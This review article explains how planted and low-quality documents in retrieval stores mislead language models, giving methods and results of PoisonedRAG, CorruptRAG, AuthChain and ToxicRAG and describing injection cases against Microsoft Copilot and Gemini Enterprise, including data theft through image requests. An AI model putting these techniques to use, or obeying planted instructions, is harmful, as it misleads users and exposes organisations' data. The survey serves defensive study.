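# Detecting and filtering planted or low-quality documents in the knowledge stores of retrieval-augmented language models

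## How a document store shapes a language model's answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents retrieved from a document store. The store may hold a company's manuals, a hospital's guidelines, a copy of Wikipedia or pages from the open web. A component called the retriever selects the few stored documents most similar to the question. The language model, called the generator, then receives the question and the selected documents together and writes the answer.

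Developers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) because a model's knowledge stops where its training stopped. In their review *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe RAG as the default way to adapt a model to knowledge outside its parameters (the numbers that training fixes), such as a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news. Retraining takes far more work than editing a page, and customers of many commercial models cannot access the parameters. So a company corrects an answer by correcting a document. Anyone else who can change the document can change the answer too, and an old page that nobody remembered to delete can have much the same effect.

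### From document to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits long documents into chunks. The simplest splitter cuts after a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and lets neighbouring chunks overlap slightly. This is fast, but as Tang and colleagues point out, it can split an idea between chunks. If one paragraph limits a policy to orders placed before January 2024 and the next paragraph falls in a separate chunk, that chunk will lack the condition. From here on, "document" means whatever unit the store holds, whether a chunk or a whole page.

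An embedding model then turns each document into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question Q arrives, the retriever embeds it as well and scores a stored text T by the formula

S(Q, T) = sim(f(Q), g(T))

where f and g are the models that embed questions and texts (often one and the same model) and sim measures how close the two lists are, for instance by the cosine of the angle between them. The retriever ranks the documents by score and passes on the k highest. Finally the system puts those k texts and the question into one prompt, with an instruction to answer from the texts, and the generator writes.

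Suppose a lamp shop runs such a system and a customer asks, "How many days do I have to return a lamp?" The system's document store holds six short documents. The scores are invented.

| Document | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Page planted by an outsider: 7 days | 0.91 |
| B | Returns policy of 2023: 60 days | 0.86 |
| C | Returns policy of 2026, now in force: 30 days | 0.84 |
| D | How to clean a lampshade | 0.58 |
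| E | Delivery times for furniture | 0.47 |
| F | Staff holiday calendar | 0.12 |

With k = 3, the generator receives A, B and C, which give three different answers, one of them right. With k = 2, it receives only A and B, and no model could work out the current policy's "30 days" from those two pages. The retriever is working correctly in both cases, since it scores pages by their similarity to the question and all three are similar to it. Deleting A would help, but the 2023 policy would still contradict the current one.

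Even in an untampered store, most of the documents retrieved for a question often do not support the correct answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 50 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries, and had a language model judge whether each of the top five documents supported the correct answer. For most questions, fewer than three did.

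In a fixed pipeline, the designer decides when a lookup happens. In newer systems that Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model chooses while it works whether to search, what to search for and how often. The stages are the same, but they may run many times for one request, and each run is another chance to retrieve a bad document.

### Planted documents and merely bad ones

Page A is a planted document, one that someone put in the store to change the system's answers. Page B is a low-quality document, one that is wrong, outdated, contradictory or irrelevant although nobody meant any harm. Both lead to a wrong answer for the customer, but they leave different traces, and a filter built for one kind can easily let the other through.

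Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, describe a filter that searches for signs of attack. It discards a document when its opening words overlap too heavily with the question, since attackers often repeat the question in a text to raise its score. The 2023 policy would pass because the shop's own staff wrote it in ordinary prose for an honest purpose. A filter that removes old pages has the opposite weakness. It catches B but passes A, because whoever planted A could give it today's date. Writing quality is also a weak clue. Some defenders flag texts with high perplexity, meaning wording that a language model predicts poorly, but Munir and colleagues note that planted text written by a language model is often more fluent than genuine web text. A planted page can also cite respectable sources.

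Fact-checking alone can miss misleading documents, because a true text about the wrong year, place or entity can also lead a model to a wrong answer. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 959 multiple-choice questions. For each question they prepared one such true text and a false text about the right year, place or entity, both pointing to the same wrong answer. On questions that a model had already answered correctly without any text, the true text shown alone led the models to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases, and the false text did so in 75.4%. When the correct text was also shown, the rates dropped to 0.9% and 21.0%.

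A fact-checker would pass all those misapplied texts, since each is true of its own year or place. The 2023 policy is the same kind of document. When asked to spot the mismatch in a separate task, the models recognised only 62.4% of the misapplied texts as not applying to the question, even though each text explicitly named its year, place or entity.

### How much harm ordinary errors do

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that an outdated passage can mislead a model even when the model also receives the current one. The study compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, then built questions with a current and an outdated answer. When Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, received the correct passage and two distracting ones, it answered 93.0% of the questions correctly and gave wrong or misleading answers to 4.3%. Adding one outdated passage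 lowered accuracy to 80.8% and raised the share of wrong or misleading answers to 14.6%. Two smaller models lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy in the same comparison. These declines occurred even though the prompt included the current date, each passage's last modification date, and an instruction to prefer the newest information.

Differences in wording probably explain the gap between the two results. The misapplied texts in MisleadQA state which year they are about, but an old encyclopedia sentence often reads as though it were still true, so it directly contradicts the new one.

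Ouyang and colleagues tried to reduce outdated results in a simulated search engine by penalising old documents in the ranking. The share of questions with an outdated document among the top five results fell from 88.4% to 49.5%, but the share with a correct document among the top five also fell, from 87.1% to 70.2%.

Yang, Ma and Du (2026) compared several kinds of ordinary document damage in *RAGStress*. Their store holds 182,546 short articles made from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with one sound version of each article and up to twelve damaged ones. They put 700 questions to five models, and in most runs the retriever supplied five articles at a time, all of one kind. The models scored between 42.3% and 86.7% with no store, and at least 98.6% with sound articles. When the articles gave a plausible wrong answer, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 75% and the much smaller Llama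 3.1 8B about 27%, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options and considerably worse than it did with no store. Mistyped figures did less damage, with every model staying above 87%. Filler that stayed on the subject without answering the question lowered scores by 5 points or less on average.

Those wrong-answer runs are a worst case, because no sound article could reach the model. When the researchers let the models retrieve from the whole store, accuracy recovered to between 74.7% and 95.0%, even though about 79% of the retrieved articles were damaged. The articles also derive from exam questions, and a single model wrote all the damaged versions, so the ranking of harms is more reliable than the percentages. These limitations do not easily explain why strong performance without a store failed to protect Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It scored higher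 than Opus 4.6 without a store (83.1% against 78.6%) but still fell to about 30% on the wrong articles.

Irrelevant text can do more harm than the filler in that test. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave a model a question and one irrelevant passage, told it to abstain if the passage held no answer, and measured how likely it was to answer anyway. They then placed a strongly distracting passage next to the correct one. Accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 11 points in all seven models they tested, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters. Irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking were also more distracting, and a second, more careful ranking step made the top ones more distracting still. A better retriever therefore does not solve the problem, because the irrelevant passages it still returns are the ones most like a real answer.

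### Who can write to a store

Planting a document requires write access, which more people have than a company might realize. If the store draws on Wikipedia or the web, the public has it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), an early demonstration of such an attack, mentions edited Wikipedia pages, fake news and purpose-built websites, and cites an earlier conservative estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A supplier has write access if a company loads the supplier's manuals or data feeds without reading them. An insider may need only permission to save a file in a folder that the system indexes, and the file then carries the company's name.

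An attacker doesn't need to read the rest of the store. Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who can neither see the stored texts nor query the generator, and they consider two levels of knowledge about the retriever. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and can compute how well a text will score before planting it. This is plausible because many systems use a public retriever, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default. In the black-box setting, the attacker can neither inspect nor query the retriever and must guess what will rank high. An insider may well know which retriever the company uses, while a stranger editing Wikipedia may not even know which systems will copy the page. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the correct answer, which is a mild assumption because anyone who can use the system can ask it.

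The attacker's knowledge of the defence matters at least as much. Munir and colleagues distinguish four levels of it. At level 0 the attacker does not know that a filter exists. At level 1 the attacker knows the filter's general design but not its settings, and at level 2 also knows which second embedding model it uses to re-examine documents. At level 3 the attacker knows everything about the filter. An attack designed around a known defence is called adaptive, and a low attack rate at level 0 shows only that a filter stops attacks that are not adaptive. Munir and colleagues tested their own filter only up to level 1 and call the missing levels the most important limitation of their evaluation.

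### Counting the errors

Suppose an attacker chooses ten target questions and, for each one, a target answer, which is the false answer the attacker wants the system to give. The store holds 1,000 documents, of which 980 are harmless and 20 are planted, two for each target question. With no filter, the system gives the target answer to nine of the ten questions. The attack success rate, the share of target questions that get the target answer, is 90%.

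Now a filter removes 16 of the 20 planted documents and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. It misses 4 planted documents, so its false negative rate is 4/20, or 20%. Its false positive rate is 49/980, or 5%. The system still gives the target answer to three of the ten questions, so the new attack success rate is 30%.

Three quarters of the removed documents were harmless, even with a false positive rate of 5%, because harmless documents vastly outnumber planted ones. The effect grows with the size of the store. One of the stores that Zou and colleagues attacked holds 2,681,468 genuine texts, so a filter with a false positive rate of only 1% would remove nearly 27,000 of them. Lowering the false negative rate also may not lower the attack success rate. If one surviving planted document is enough to change an answer, a filter can catch half of the planted documents without preventing any of the attacks.

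Attack success rates must be reported with accuracy on ordinary questions, since a system that refused every question would have an attack success rate of zero. Wang and colleagues saw a mild form of this tradeoff when they told their models to use only texts that apply to the question and otherwise to abstain. The share of cases in which a misapplied text misled the models fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, but the models' accuracy when given only the correct text also fell, from 98.7% to 91.3%.

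### Where a defender can act

The lamp shop has four chances to stop the wrong answer. The first comes before a document enters the store, when staff or software can check who sent it and refuse it or hold it back. This check could stop page A, but nobody knows at that point which questions the page will be retrieved for, and page B rightly passed the same check in 2023.

Once documents are in the store, a defender can take as long as necessary to compare them with one another. This stage may reveal problems that were not apparent when the documents were added, such as two policies that contradict each other, a batch of near-identical pages, or one page that the retriever returns for many unrelated questions.

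After retrieval, only k documents remain and the question is known, so a defender can examine each document closely, but the customer has to wait while this happens. Munir and colleagues filter documents at this point, between retriever and generator. Their most thorough setting, in which a language model checks the documents, adds 16 to 19 seconds to each question.

The defender has the best evidence after a wrong answer, because they can trace a known failure back to the documents that caused it. But by then the error has led at least one customer to keep a lamp they could have returned, and the search starts only if somebody notices the mistake.

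## PoisonedRAG and attacks that need only one document

A planted document has no effect unless the retriever ranks it among the k texts most similar to a question. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied only this step, trying to make texts that a retriever would return for many different questions, including ones the attacker had never seen. Researchers call such a document a hub, and a defender can look for hubs by counting how often the retriever returns each document.

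The team began with an ordinary passage, cut to 50 tokens, and replaced its tokens one at a time for 5,000 steps. At each step they used the retriever's parameters to estimate which replacement would most increase the passage's average similarity to a set of training questions. To make several passages, they grouped similar training questions and made one passage for each group. The finished passages are strings of mostly unrelated words, with a few that fit the topic, such as the name of a basketball team in the passage for basketball questions.

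The attack counted as a success if at least one planted passage appeared among the top 20 documents for a new question. With Contriever, a retriever that Meta trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages, a single planted passage succeeded for 84.2% of new questions from Natural Questions, and ten passages succeeded for 98.1%. Retrievers trained on labelled pairs were harder to attack. With one of them, DPR-nq, fifty passages succeeded for only 18.8% of questions. With 500 passages, though, the attack succeeded for at least half the questions on every retriever in the main test.

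These passages had weaknesses that a defender could use. They worked only on the retriever they were made for, and BM25, an older method that ranks documents by shared words, never returned them. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, separated them almost perfectly from genuine Wikipedia text because it predicted their wording poorly. Their embedding vectors also had unusually large magnitudes, which raises a similarity score based on the inner product. When Zhong and colleagues capped the magnitude, the attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the retriever's accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 56.7% to 53.4%.

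The larger limitation is that these passages contain nothing that answers a question. Zhong and colleagues measured only retrieval, without a generator. When Zou and colleagues later ran the same attack on a complete system, 99% of the texts retrieved for their target questions were planted, but the generator gave the attacker's chosen answer to only 1% of the questions.

### The two conditions

PoisonedRAG, the attack that Zou and colleagues designed, aims at the answer itself. Suppose the attacker has M target questions Q₁ to Q_M, with a target answer R for each. Write D for the clean store, Γ for the set of planted texts and G for the generator. The attacker wants to choose Γ so as to maximise

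(1/M) · Σ 1[ G(Qᵢ, top-k(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

where top-k(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ) is the set of k texts that the retriever selects from the poisoned store, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The expression is simply the attack success rate.

Maximising this objective directly is impractical because the attacker usually can't see the generator's parameters, and even with access it would take a great deal of computation. PoisonedRAG instead derives two conditions from the formula. The retrieval condition is that a planted text must be among the top k retrieved texts, since otherwise it can't affect the answer. The generation condition is that the text should lead a language model to the target answer when it is the only text in the prompt, which an attacker can test on their own. This second condition assumes that a text that works alone will usually also work alongside others.

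A text can easily meet one condition and fail the other. If the planted text is only a copy of the question, the retriever always returns it, but the generator gives the target answer for only 3% of the Natural Questions targets. If it is only a short false story, the generator tends to repeat the false claim, but the retriever often misses the text. In a test of such stories, only 48% of the retrieved texts were planted, and the attack's success rate was 69%.

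PoisonedRAG therefore builds each planted text from two parts. A language model writes the generation part, a passage of about 30 words that supports the target answer. The attacker then asks a model the target question with only this passage as context, and requests a new passage if the model doesn't give the target answer. This took between one and three attempts on average. For the retrieval part, an attacker without access to the retriever puts the question in front of the passage, since no text is more similar to the question than the question itself. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can start from the question and swap tokens to raise the similarity score further, much as in the earlier attack. This optimization takes about 26 seconds per text.

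### Results with five texts per question

For the main test, Zou and colleagues took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three collections, Natural Questions, HotpotQA (whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles) and MS-MARCO (built from searches on Microsoft's Bing). They used GPT-4 to generate a false answer to each question and checked that it differed from the true one. They planted five texts per question and set k to 5. Without any planted texts, the generator, Google's PaLM 2, answered between 70% and 83% of the questions correctly, depending on the collection.

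The black-box attack succeeded on 97% of the Natural Questions targets, although the store also held 2,681,468 clean texts. It succeeded on 99% of the HotpotQA targets and 91% of the MS-MARCO targets. The size of the store gave almost no protection, because texts on other subjects don't change a planted text's rank. In a store of 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions targets.

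Access to the retriever helped little. The white-box attack had success rates of 97%, 94% and 90% on the three collections. It got more planted texts into the top five, but the researchers suspect that the token swaps slightly damaged the meaning. They also suspect that the plainly worded question at the start of a black-box text helps the generator connect the passage to the question. Keeping the choice of retriever secret therefore offers a company little protection against this attack.

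To examine the generation condition separately, the researchers fixed the number of planted texts among the five in the prompt. The table gives the success rates of the black-box version.

| Planted texts among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

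Two planted texts out of five were enough to control most of the answers. Zhang and colleagues found that the three genuine texts often do not support the correct answer, which may explain this result.

The table also explains how the attack's success changes with the number of planted texts and with k, the number of documents retrieved. With k at 5, success rises with each additional planted text up to five, then levels off because no more fit in the prompt. If k grows while the number of planted texts stays at five, every extra document is probably clean and success falls, but slowly. With k at 50, when only about a tenth of the retrieved texts were planted, the black-box attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA targets. Retrieving 50 documents also takes more computation for every answer, and an attacker can respond by planting more texts.

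Self-RAG and CRAG assess whether retrieved texts are relevant and useful before relying on them, but they lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only to 77% and 78%, because the planted texts are highly relevant. The attack did worst against an agent that chooses its own searches, succeeding 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three collections. This may be partly because an agent often doesn't search for the user's exact words.

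Users who ask other questions would hardly notice the attack. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 non-target questions, the retriever returned a text planted in the black-box attack for 0.3% of them, and no answer changed. An operator who checks the system with a fixed set of ordinary test questions would see nothing wrong.

The attack sometimes failed because enough clean texts remained in the prompt to supply the correct answer, or because the planted text itself mentioned the correct answer and the generator used it. When GPT-4 wrote the planted texts, it occasionally set the falsehood in an alternate universe. The generator could then explain that the false answer held only there, but the automatic scoring still recorded a success because it counted any output containing the target answer. When people checked the answers instead, the black-box success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions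 fell from 97% to 92%.

These experiments used PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna as generators, all now several generations old, so the 97% result is not an estimate for current systems. Later work has repeated PoisonedRAG on newer models, but mostly with one planted text instead of five.

### Why perplexity checks and paraphrasing failed

The perplexity check that caught the nonsensical texts of 2023 works poorly on PoisonedRAG texts because they are mostly fluent. GPT-4 writes the generation part, and in the black-box version the retrieval part is an ordinary question. Zou and colleagues found that a perplexity threshold low enough to catch most planted texts would also discard a large fraction of the clean ones. White-box texts were slightly easier to detect because the token swaps leave some odd wording.

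The researchers name cl100k_base as the model that computed the perplexity in that test, but this is an OpenAI tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and cannot predict them, so it is unclear how they obtained the scores. The general conclusion still seems safe. *One Shot Dominance* (2025), by Chang, Li and colleagues, measured perplexity with GPT-2 and found an average of about 70 for PoisonedRAG texts, against 381 for an attack that pastes commands into the document. The paper's own attack, AuthChain, scored 33.

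The paraphrasing defense has a language model rewrite the user's question before retrieval, so that a planted text built around the original wording may rank lower. Zou's team had GPT-4 write five new versions of each target question. The black-box attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO.

The paraphrasing defence can't do much better than this, because an embedding retriever is supposed to return similar results for two questions with the same meaning. If rewording a question stopped the retriever from finding the planted text, it would often stop it from finding the genuine ones too. On HotpotQA, all five retrieved texts were still planted ones after paraphrasing.

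A third defence, removing duplicates, had no effect. The researchers computed a hash of each text (a short fingerprint that changes completely if one character changes) and deleted texts with the same hash. GPT-4 had worded each generation part differently, so no two planted texts had the same hash.

### From five documents to one

The five texts are still far from independent. In the black-box version they all begin with the same sentence and support the same false answer, so their embeddings lie close together. Hashing does not detect this similarity, but a defender can find it by comparing the embeddings. Each text also requires another edit or upload that a moderator might notice. Zhang and colleagues give both cost and the risk of detection as reasons to limit the attacker to one text per question. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) do not assume that every system detects repeated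 insertions, and they treat the case where an attacker can write only once as a separate scenario.

A single planted text is less likely to determine the answer because, with k at 5, it shares the prompt with four others. Some of these usually contain the correct answer. PoisonedRAG had no way to counter them, so one planted text among the five succeeded only about half the time. Three later attacks each give the generator a reason to disregard the other texts.

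**CorruptRAG**, by Zhang and colleagues, presents the true answer as outdated. The planted text repeats the question, describes the correct answer as an error still found in old sources, and gives the target answer as the current one. The genuine documents then seem to confirm the planted one, because they contain the answer it describes as outdated. The attack exploits a generator's reasonable preference for newer information. A generator should prefer a shop's 2026 returns policy to the one from 2023, but it often has only the wording of the documents to tell which is newer.

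The basic version fills in a fixed template. In a second version, a language model rewrites the filled-in template as an ordinary statement of fact, so that the falsehood also affects answers to related questions. For example, the template version might change the answer to a question about which century we live in but not to a yes-or-no question about the same fact, while the rewritten version is meant to change both.

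CorruptRAG also differs from prompt injection, in which a document contains commands addressed to the model. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that uses a language model to find such commands. It caught 95% of the prompt injections but only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts, and it wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless items in the CorruptRAG test. Telling the generator to ignore commands in the documents made almost no difference either, because CorruptRAG contains none. Retrieving more documents also helped little, and success stayed at a similar level as the number in the prompt rose from 5 to 30. A stronger version of that defence, called correct knowledge expansion, cut the success of single-text PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG still succeeded on about 80% of the targets.

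Chang and colleagues designed **AuthChain** for questions that link several people, places or events. It relies on passages that look complete and authoritative. Software first extracts what the question asks for, which entities it names and how they are related. A language model writes a passage containing the target answer, and revises it if a check finds that any entities or relations are missing. The model then adds a recently dated endorsement from an institution that suits the topic. The passage does not need to copy the question to rank high, because it covers every element of the question. The retriever placed the AuthChain text in the top five for 91% to 98% of the questions.

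To test the endorsement separately, the researchers took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without documents and changed the correct answer in genuine documents to a wrong one. When three quarters of the documents in the mixed store were correct, GPT-4o gave the wrong answer only 2.5% of the time. After they added the signs of authority to the altered documents, the figure rose to 46.1%. Neither the model's own knowledge nor a large majority of correct documents reliably protected against a fake endorsement.

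In a related experiment, Chang and colleagues rewrote genuine documents in the same complete form, so that each one contained all the elements of the question and the links between them. With three quarters of the documents in the mixed store poisoned, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 88.2%. A company could do the same on its own pages by putting the product, date and condition of a rule in the same paragraph, although this group of papers includes no test of that as a defence.

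ToxicRAG, published in September 2026, combines the two approaches. Its text acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that supposedly overturned it, and attributes the target answer to several organisations. Lu and colleagues request up to 15 names by default. For the lamp shop, such a page would state that customers used to have 30 days, then give a plausible history of how the period became shorter. ToxicRAG thus supplies a cause for the change, which CorruptRAG only asserts. A separate model call checks whether the text leads to the target answer, with up to two revisions if it does not.

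### Success at equal budgets

Each of the three teams also tested PoisonedRAG with only one text per question, so the attacks can be compared using the same number of texts. The table shows success rates on Natural Questions with five retrieved documents. A dash means the team did not test that attack.

| Attack, one text per question | Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Chang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Lu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B |
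|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 52% | 44% | 46% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 89% | – | 57% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 85% | – | 77% |
| AuthChain | – | 81% | 82% |
| ToxicRAG | – | – | 91% |

Results for PoisonedRAG agree well across tests with different generators and retrievers. With one text, it succeeds about half the time, close to the 48% that Zou's team had measured on an older model. The newer attacks do much better in every test, but it is far less clear which of them is strongest. The template version of CorruptRAG succeeded on 89% of targets in its designers' own test and 57% in a rival team's test. The tests differ in both generators and scoring. In the ToxicRAG study, a language model judged whether the answer adopted the false claim, while Chang and colleagues only checked whether the output contained the target answer.

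ToxicRAG's first place deserves particular caution. The original Natural Questions store has over 2.6 million documents, but Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 clean passages and added 100 planted ones. Planted documents made up nearly half of the store and nearly half of a typical prompt. Many of the planted documents in a prompt were written for other questions, so the test differs from one with a single planted text among four genuine ones. In the larger MS-MARCO sample, with 9,139 clean passages, ToxicRAG succeeded on 61% to 63% of the targets and led the best competitor by at most 4 percentage points.

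The results also come from single runs, and the different attacks may have faced different questions. In the main comparison, ToxicRAG succeeded on 88% of the Natural Questions targets with Llama 3 8B as the generator. In a later test of several retrievers, what appears to be the same set-up gave 71%. This 17-point gap is much larger than ToxicRAG's 5-point lead over AuthChain on the same model. The authors claim no statistical significance.

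ToxicRAG outperformed PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions even though one of its texts ranked first for only 47% of the questions, against 90% for PoisonedRAG. A planted text has to reach the prompt but doesn't have to rank first, so a defence that treats only the highest-ranked document as suspect would miss many planted texts.

GPT-4o was hardly safer than its predecessors. Chang and colleagues also tested AuthChain on DeepSeek-V3-0324, a large open-weight model from March 2025, and it succeeded on 80% to 87% of the targets, depending on the collection. None of these studies tested a leading 2026 model. In the exam-based test of damaged articles described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted plausible wrong articles much better than a small model did, but those articles had no invented authorities and no story about why the true answer was obsolete. I expect the strongest current models to do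 better than GPT-4o here, but there are no measurements to show by how much.

Defences that make the generator assess its evidence considerably reduced AuthChain's success. InstructRAG has the model explain how the documents support an answer, and AstuteRAG compares the documents with what the model learned in training. With GPT-4o, the success rate fell from between 81% and 88% to between 23% and 40%. Chang and colleagues emphasise that AuthChain still beats older attacks under these defences, but the defences also stopped more than half of the attacks that had succeeded without them. AstuteRAG probably helps less with subjects that the model's training data doesn't cover. That data may well include who wrote a famous song, but not a small shop's returns policy, and private facts of that kind are a main reason to build a document store.

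### What the tests assume

All these attackers know the target question in advance, usually word for word. Paraphrasing tests suggest that the exact wording matters only moderately, since AuthChain lost at most 6 percentage points when the question was reworded and sometimes gained a few. Success fell further when Chang and colleagues placed three rounds of related dialogue before the target question. AuthChain's success rate against GPT-3.5 dropped from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions, and single-text PoisonedRAG's fell to between 16% and 27% across the three collections. They suspect that the earlier exchanges supplied evidence for the correct answer. Since people often use chatbots this way, success rates measured on isolated questions may be higher than the attacks would achieve in practice.

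The questions are also unusually convenient for an attacker because each has a short factual answer, which makes it easy to choose a false alternative and to score the result. These percentages do not apply to slanting a long comparison of two products or a summary of medical evidence, which is a different problem. CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG also need an accepted answer to discredit, so they suit settled facts better than questions on which sources disagree.

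The instructions to the generator also matter. Zou and colleagues told it to answer from the supplied texts, and to reply that it did not know if the texts contained no answer. Such instructions are normal for these systems and keep the model from making things up, but following them also means relying on whatever the retriever returns, including a planted text.

The assumption that most favors the attacker is that the planted text gets into the store and stays there intact. In every experiment, the researchers inserted the text themselves, and it remained unaltered until someone asked the question. No editor reverted it, no spam filter removed it, and no splitter divided it. A ToxicRAG text of up to 220 words could be split so that its account of the supposed change falls into one chunk and the new answer into the next. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested stores with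 strict content checks or access controls.

An attack's success depends heavily on whether the planted text gets into the knowledge store. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a false edit to a public encyclopedia has a one-in-five chance of still being there when a system copies the page. An attack that succeeds on 90% of targets in the laboratory would then succeed on 18%. An attacker who needs five such edits, each with the same independent chance, would get all five into the copy only about 3 times in 10,000.

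## Planted documents in workplace assistants and public search

In the experiments described so far, researchers attacked systems they had built themselves. Commercial assistants add access permissions, citations and screening tools, any of which might stop an attack, but security researchers have got planted documents past these protections in products from Microsoft and Google. The workplace cases below are all demonstrations, not known attacks on real companies. On the public web, people also plant pages to change the answers that real users receive.

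### A false sales report in Microsoft 365 Copilot

RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, tested Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant that answers employees' questions from files in SharePoint, Microsoft's shared document storage. In their scenario, the attacker is a saleswoman at a fictional company. She can save and share files but can't change anyone else's files or questions. The title refers to the "confused deputy", a computer security term for a program tricked into acting for someone who has fewer permissions than it does.

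The saleswoman wants the sales director to close a region that is doing well. Her manager has filed a genuine report showing that revenue there rose, so she saves a false report with a similar title showing that it fell. This attack failed because Copilot retrieved and presented both reports, with links and authors' names, so the director could see that one of them had to be wrong.

The planted document worked only after the researchers added an instruction to disregard all other documents. Copilot then left out the genuine report. Another added sentence made Copilot omit the citation, so the director could no longer see who had written the source. A third, which marked the content as confidential, made Copilot refuse to answer questions on the subject, even from the genuine report.

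A filter that caught only the added instructions would have left the director with the two contradictory reports, which is much safer. Microsoft offers Prompt Shield to detect such instructions, but RoyChowdhury and colleagues warn that even accurate detectors miss some attacks and block some harmless requests. An assistant also cannot ignore every instruction in a retrieved file, because an employee may ask for a summary that follows the company's guide to writing summaries, and the assistant then has to follow the guide.

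The team also measured how quickly the attack took effect. With 100 genuine documents on the topic and one planted document, Copilot's answer changed after 74 seconds. With 500 genuine and 50 planted documents, it took 406 seconds. After the attacker deleted the false report, Copilot kept using it for about 42 seconds and cited a link that no longer worked. Even in that short time, a director might ask Copilot about the topic and save the answer in a new document. The false figures would then remain in the store under an honest employee's name, even though the original had been deleted.

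RoyChowdhury and colleagues report these times but not how often the attack works. Some of the printed replies combine the genuine revenue with the false percentages, which suggests they are illustrations rather than exact transcripts. The paper proposes defences but reports no change to Copilot.

### One shared file, and an email that steals data

*RAG Poisoning*, a post by Zenity Labs, a security company's research group, describes a simpler attack on the same product. An employee wants a colleague to believe a false claim about who will be Microsoft's next chief executive. She creates and shares a Word file containing the question, followed by a passage that a language model wrote to support the false answer, the same two parts as in PoisonedRAG. Because both employees are in the same organisation, Copilot can use the file when answering the colleague, even though he has neither opened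 nor accepted it. When he asked the question, Copilot gave the false name.

The answer also showed the source and its author, which Zenity treats as a flaw in the attack. The post covers one question, does not give the number of attempts, and mentions no response from Microsoft.

Here a false claim was apparently enough, while the false sales report also needed instructions. This is most likely because no genuine document named a next chief executive, so Copilot had nothing to compare with the planted one. Zenity's file was also written to fit one exact question, and the two tests may have used different versions of Copilot, so the comparison is only suggestive.

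In 2025, the security company Noma found GeminiJack, an attack that used a planted document to steal information from Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies. The flaw also affected Vertex AI Search, a Google platform for building search tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. An attacker needed only to send a document, calendar invitation or email containing hidden instructions, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*. When the assistant later retrieved that item during a search, the instructions could make it place company data in a request for an image. The employee's browser then sent the data to the attacker's server when it tried to load the image.

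Noma found the flaw in June 2025, reported it to Google the same day, and demonstrated the theft in a video. The two companies resolved the problem by November, but SC Media noted that Google has not disclosed how the fix works. The press reports rely on Noma's account and describe what an attacker could have done, but mention no victim.

This attack can work without giving the employee a false answer, so fact-checking would not detect it, and an attack success rate based on target answers would not count it. GeminiJack also widens the group of people with write access. If the assistant searches an employee's mailbox, anyone who knows the email address can add a document to the store by sending an email.

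A detector of hidden commands might have stopped GeminiJack and the successful version of the sales report. It would probably have found nothing in Zenity's file, because that method requires only a false account of the facts. Most pages that people plant on the public web also contain false accounts rather than hidden commands.

### The Pravda network

A chatbot with web search uses a search engine's index as its document store, and anyone with a website can try to get pages into it. The Pravda network, launched in April 2022, consists of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin commentators and government agencies in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024 and traced its administration to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

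The best-known evidence that its claims reach chatbots is an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to the full text, reproduced by the AI Incident Database (2025), the auditors tested each chatbot on 15 of these claims, using three prompts per claim. They asked about the claim neutrally, asked for details as if it were true, and tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions meant to bypass its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither.

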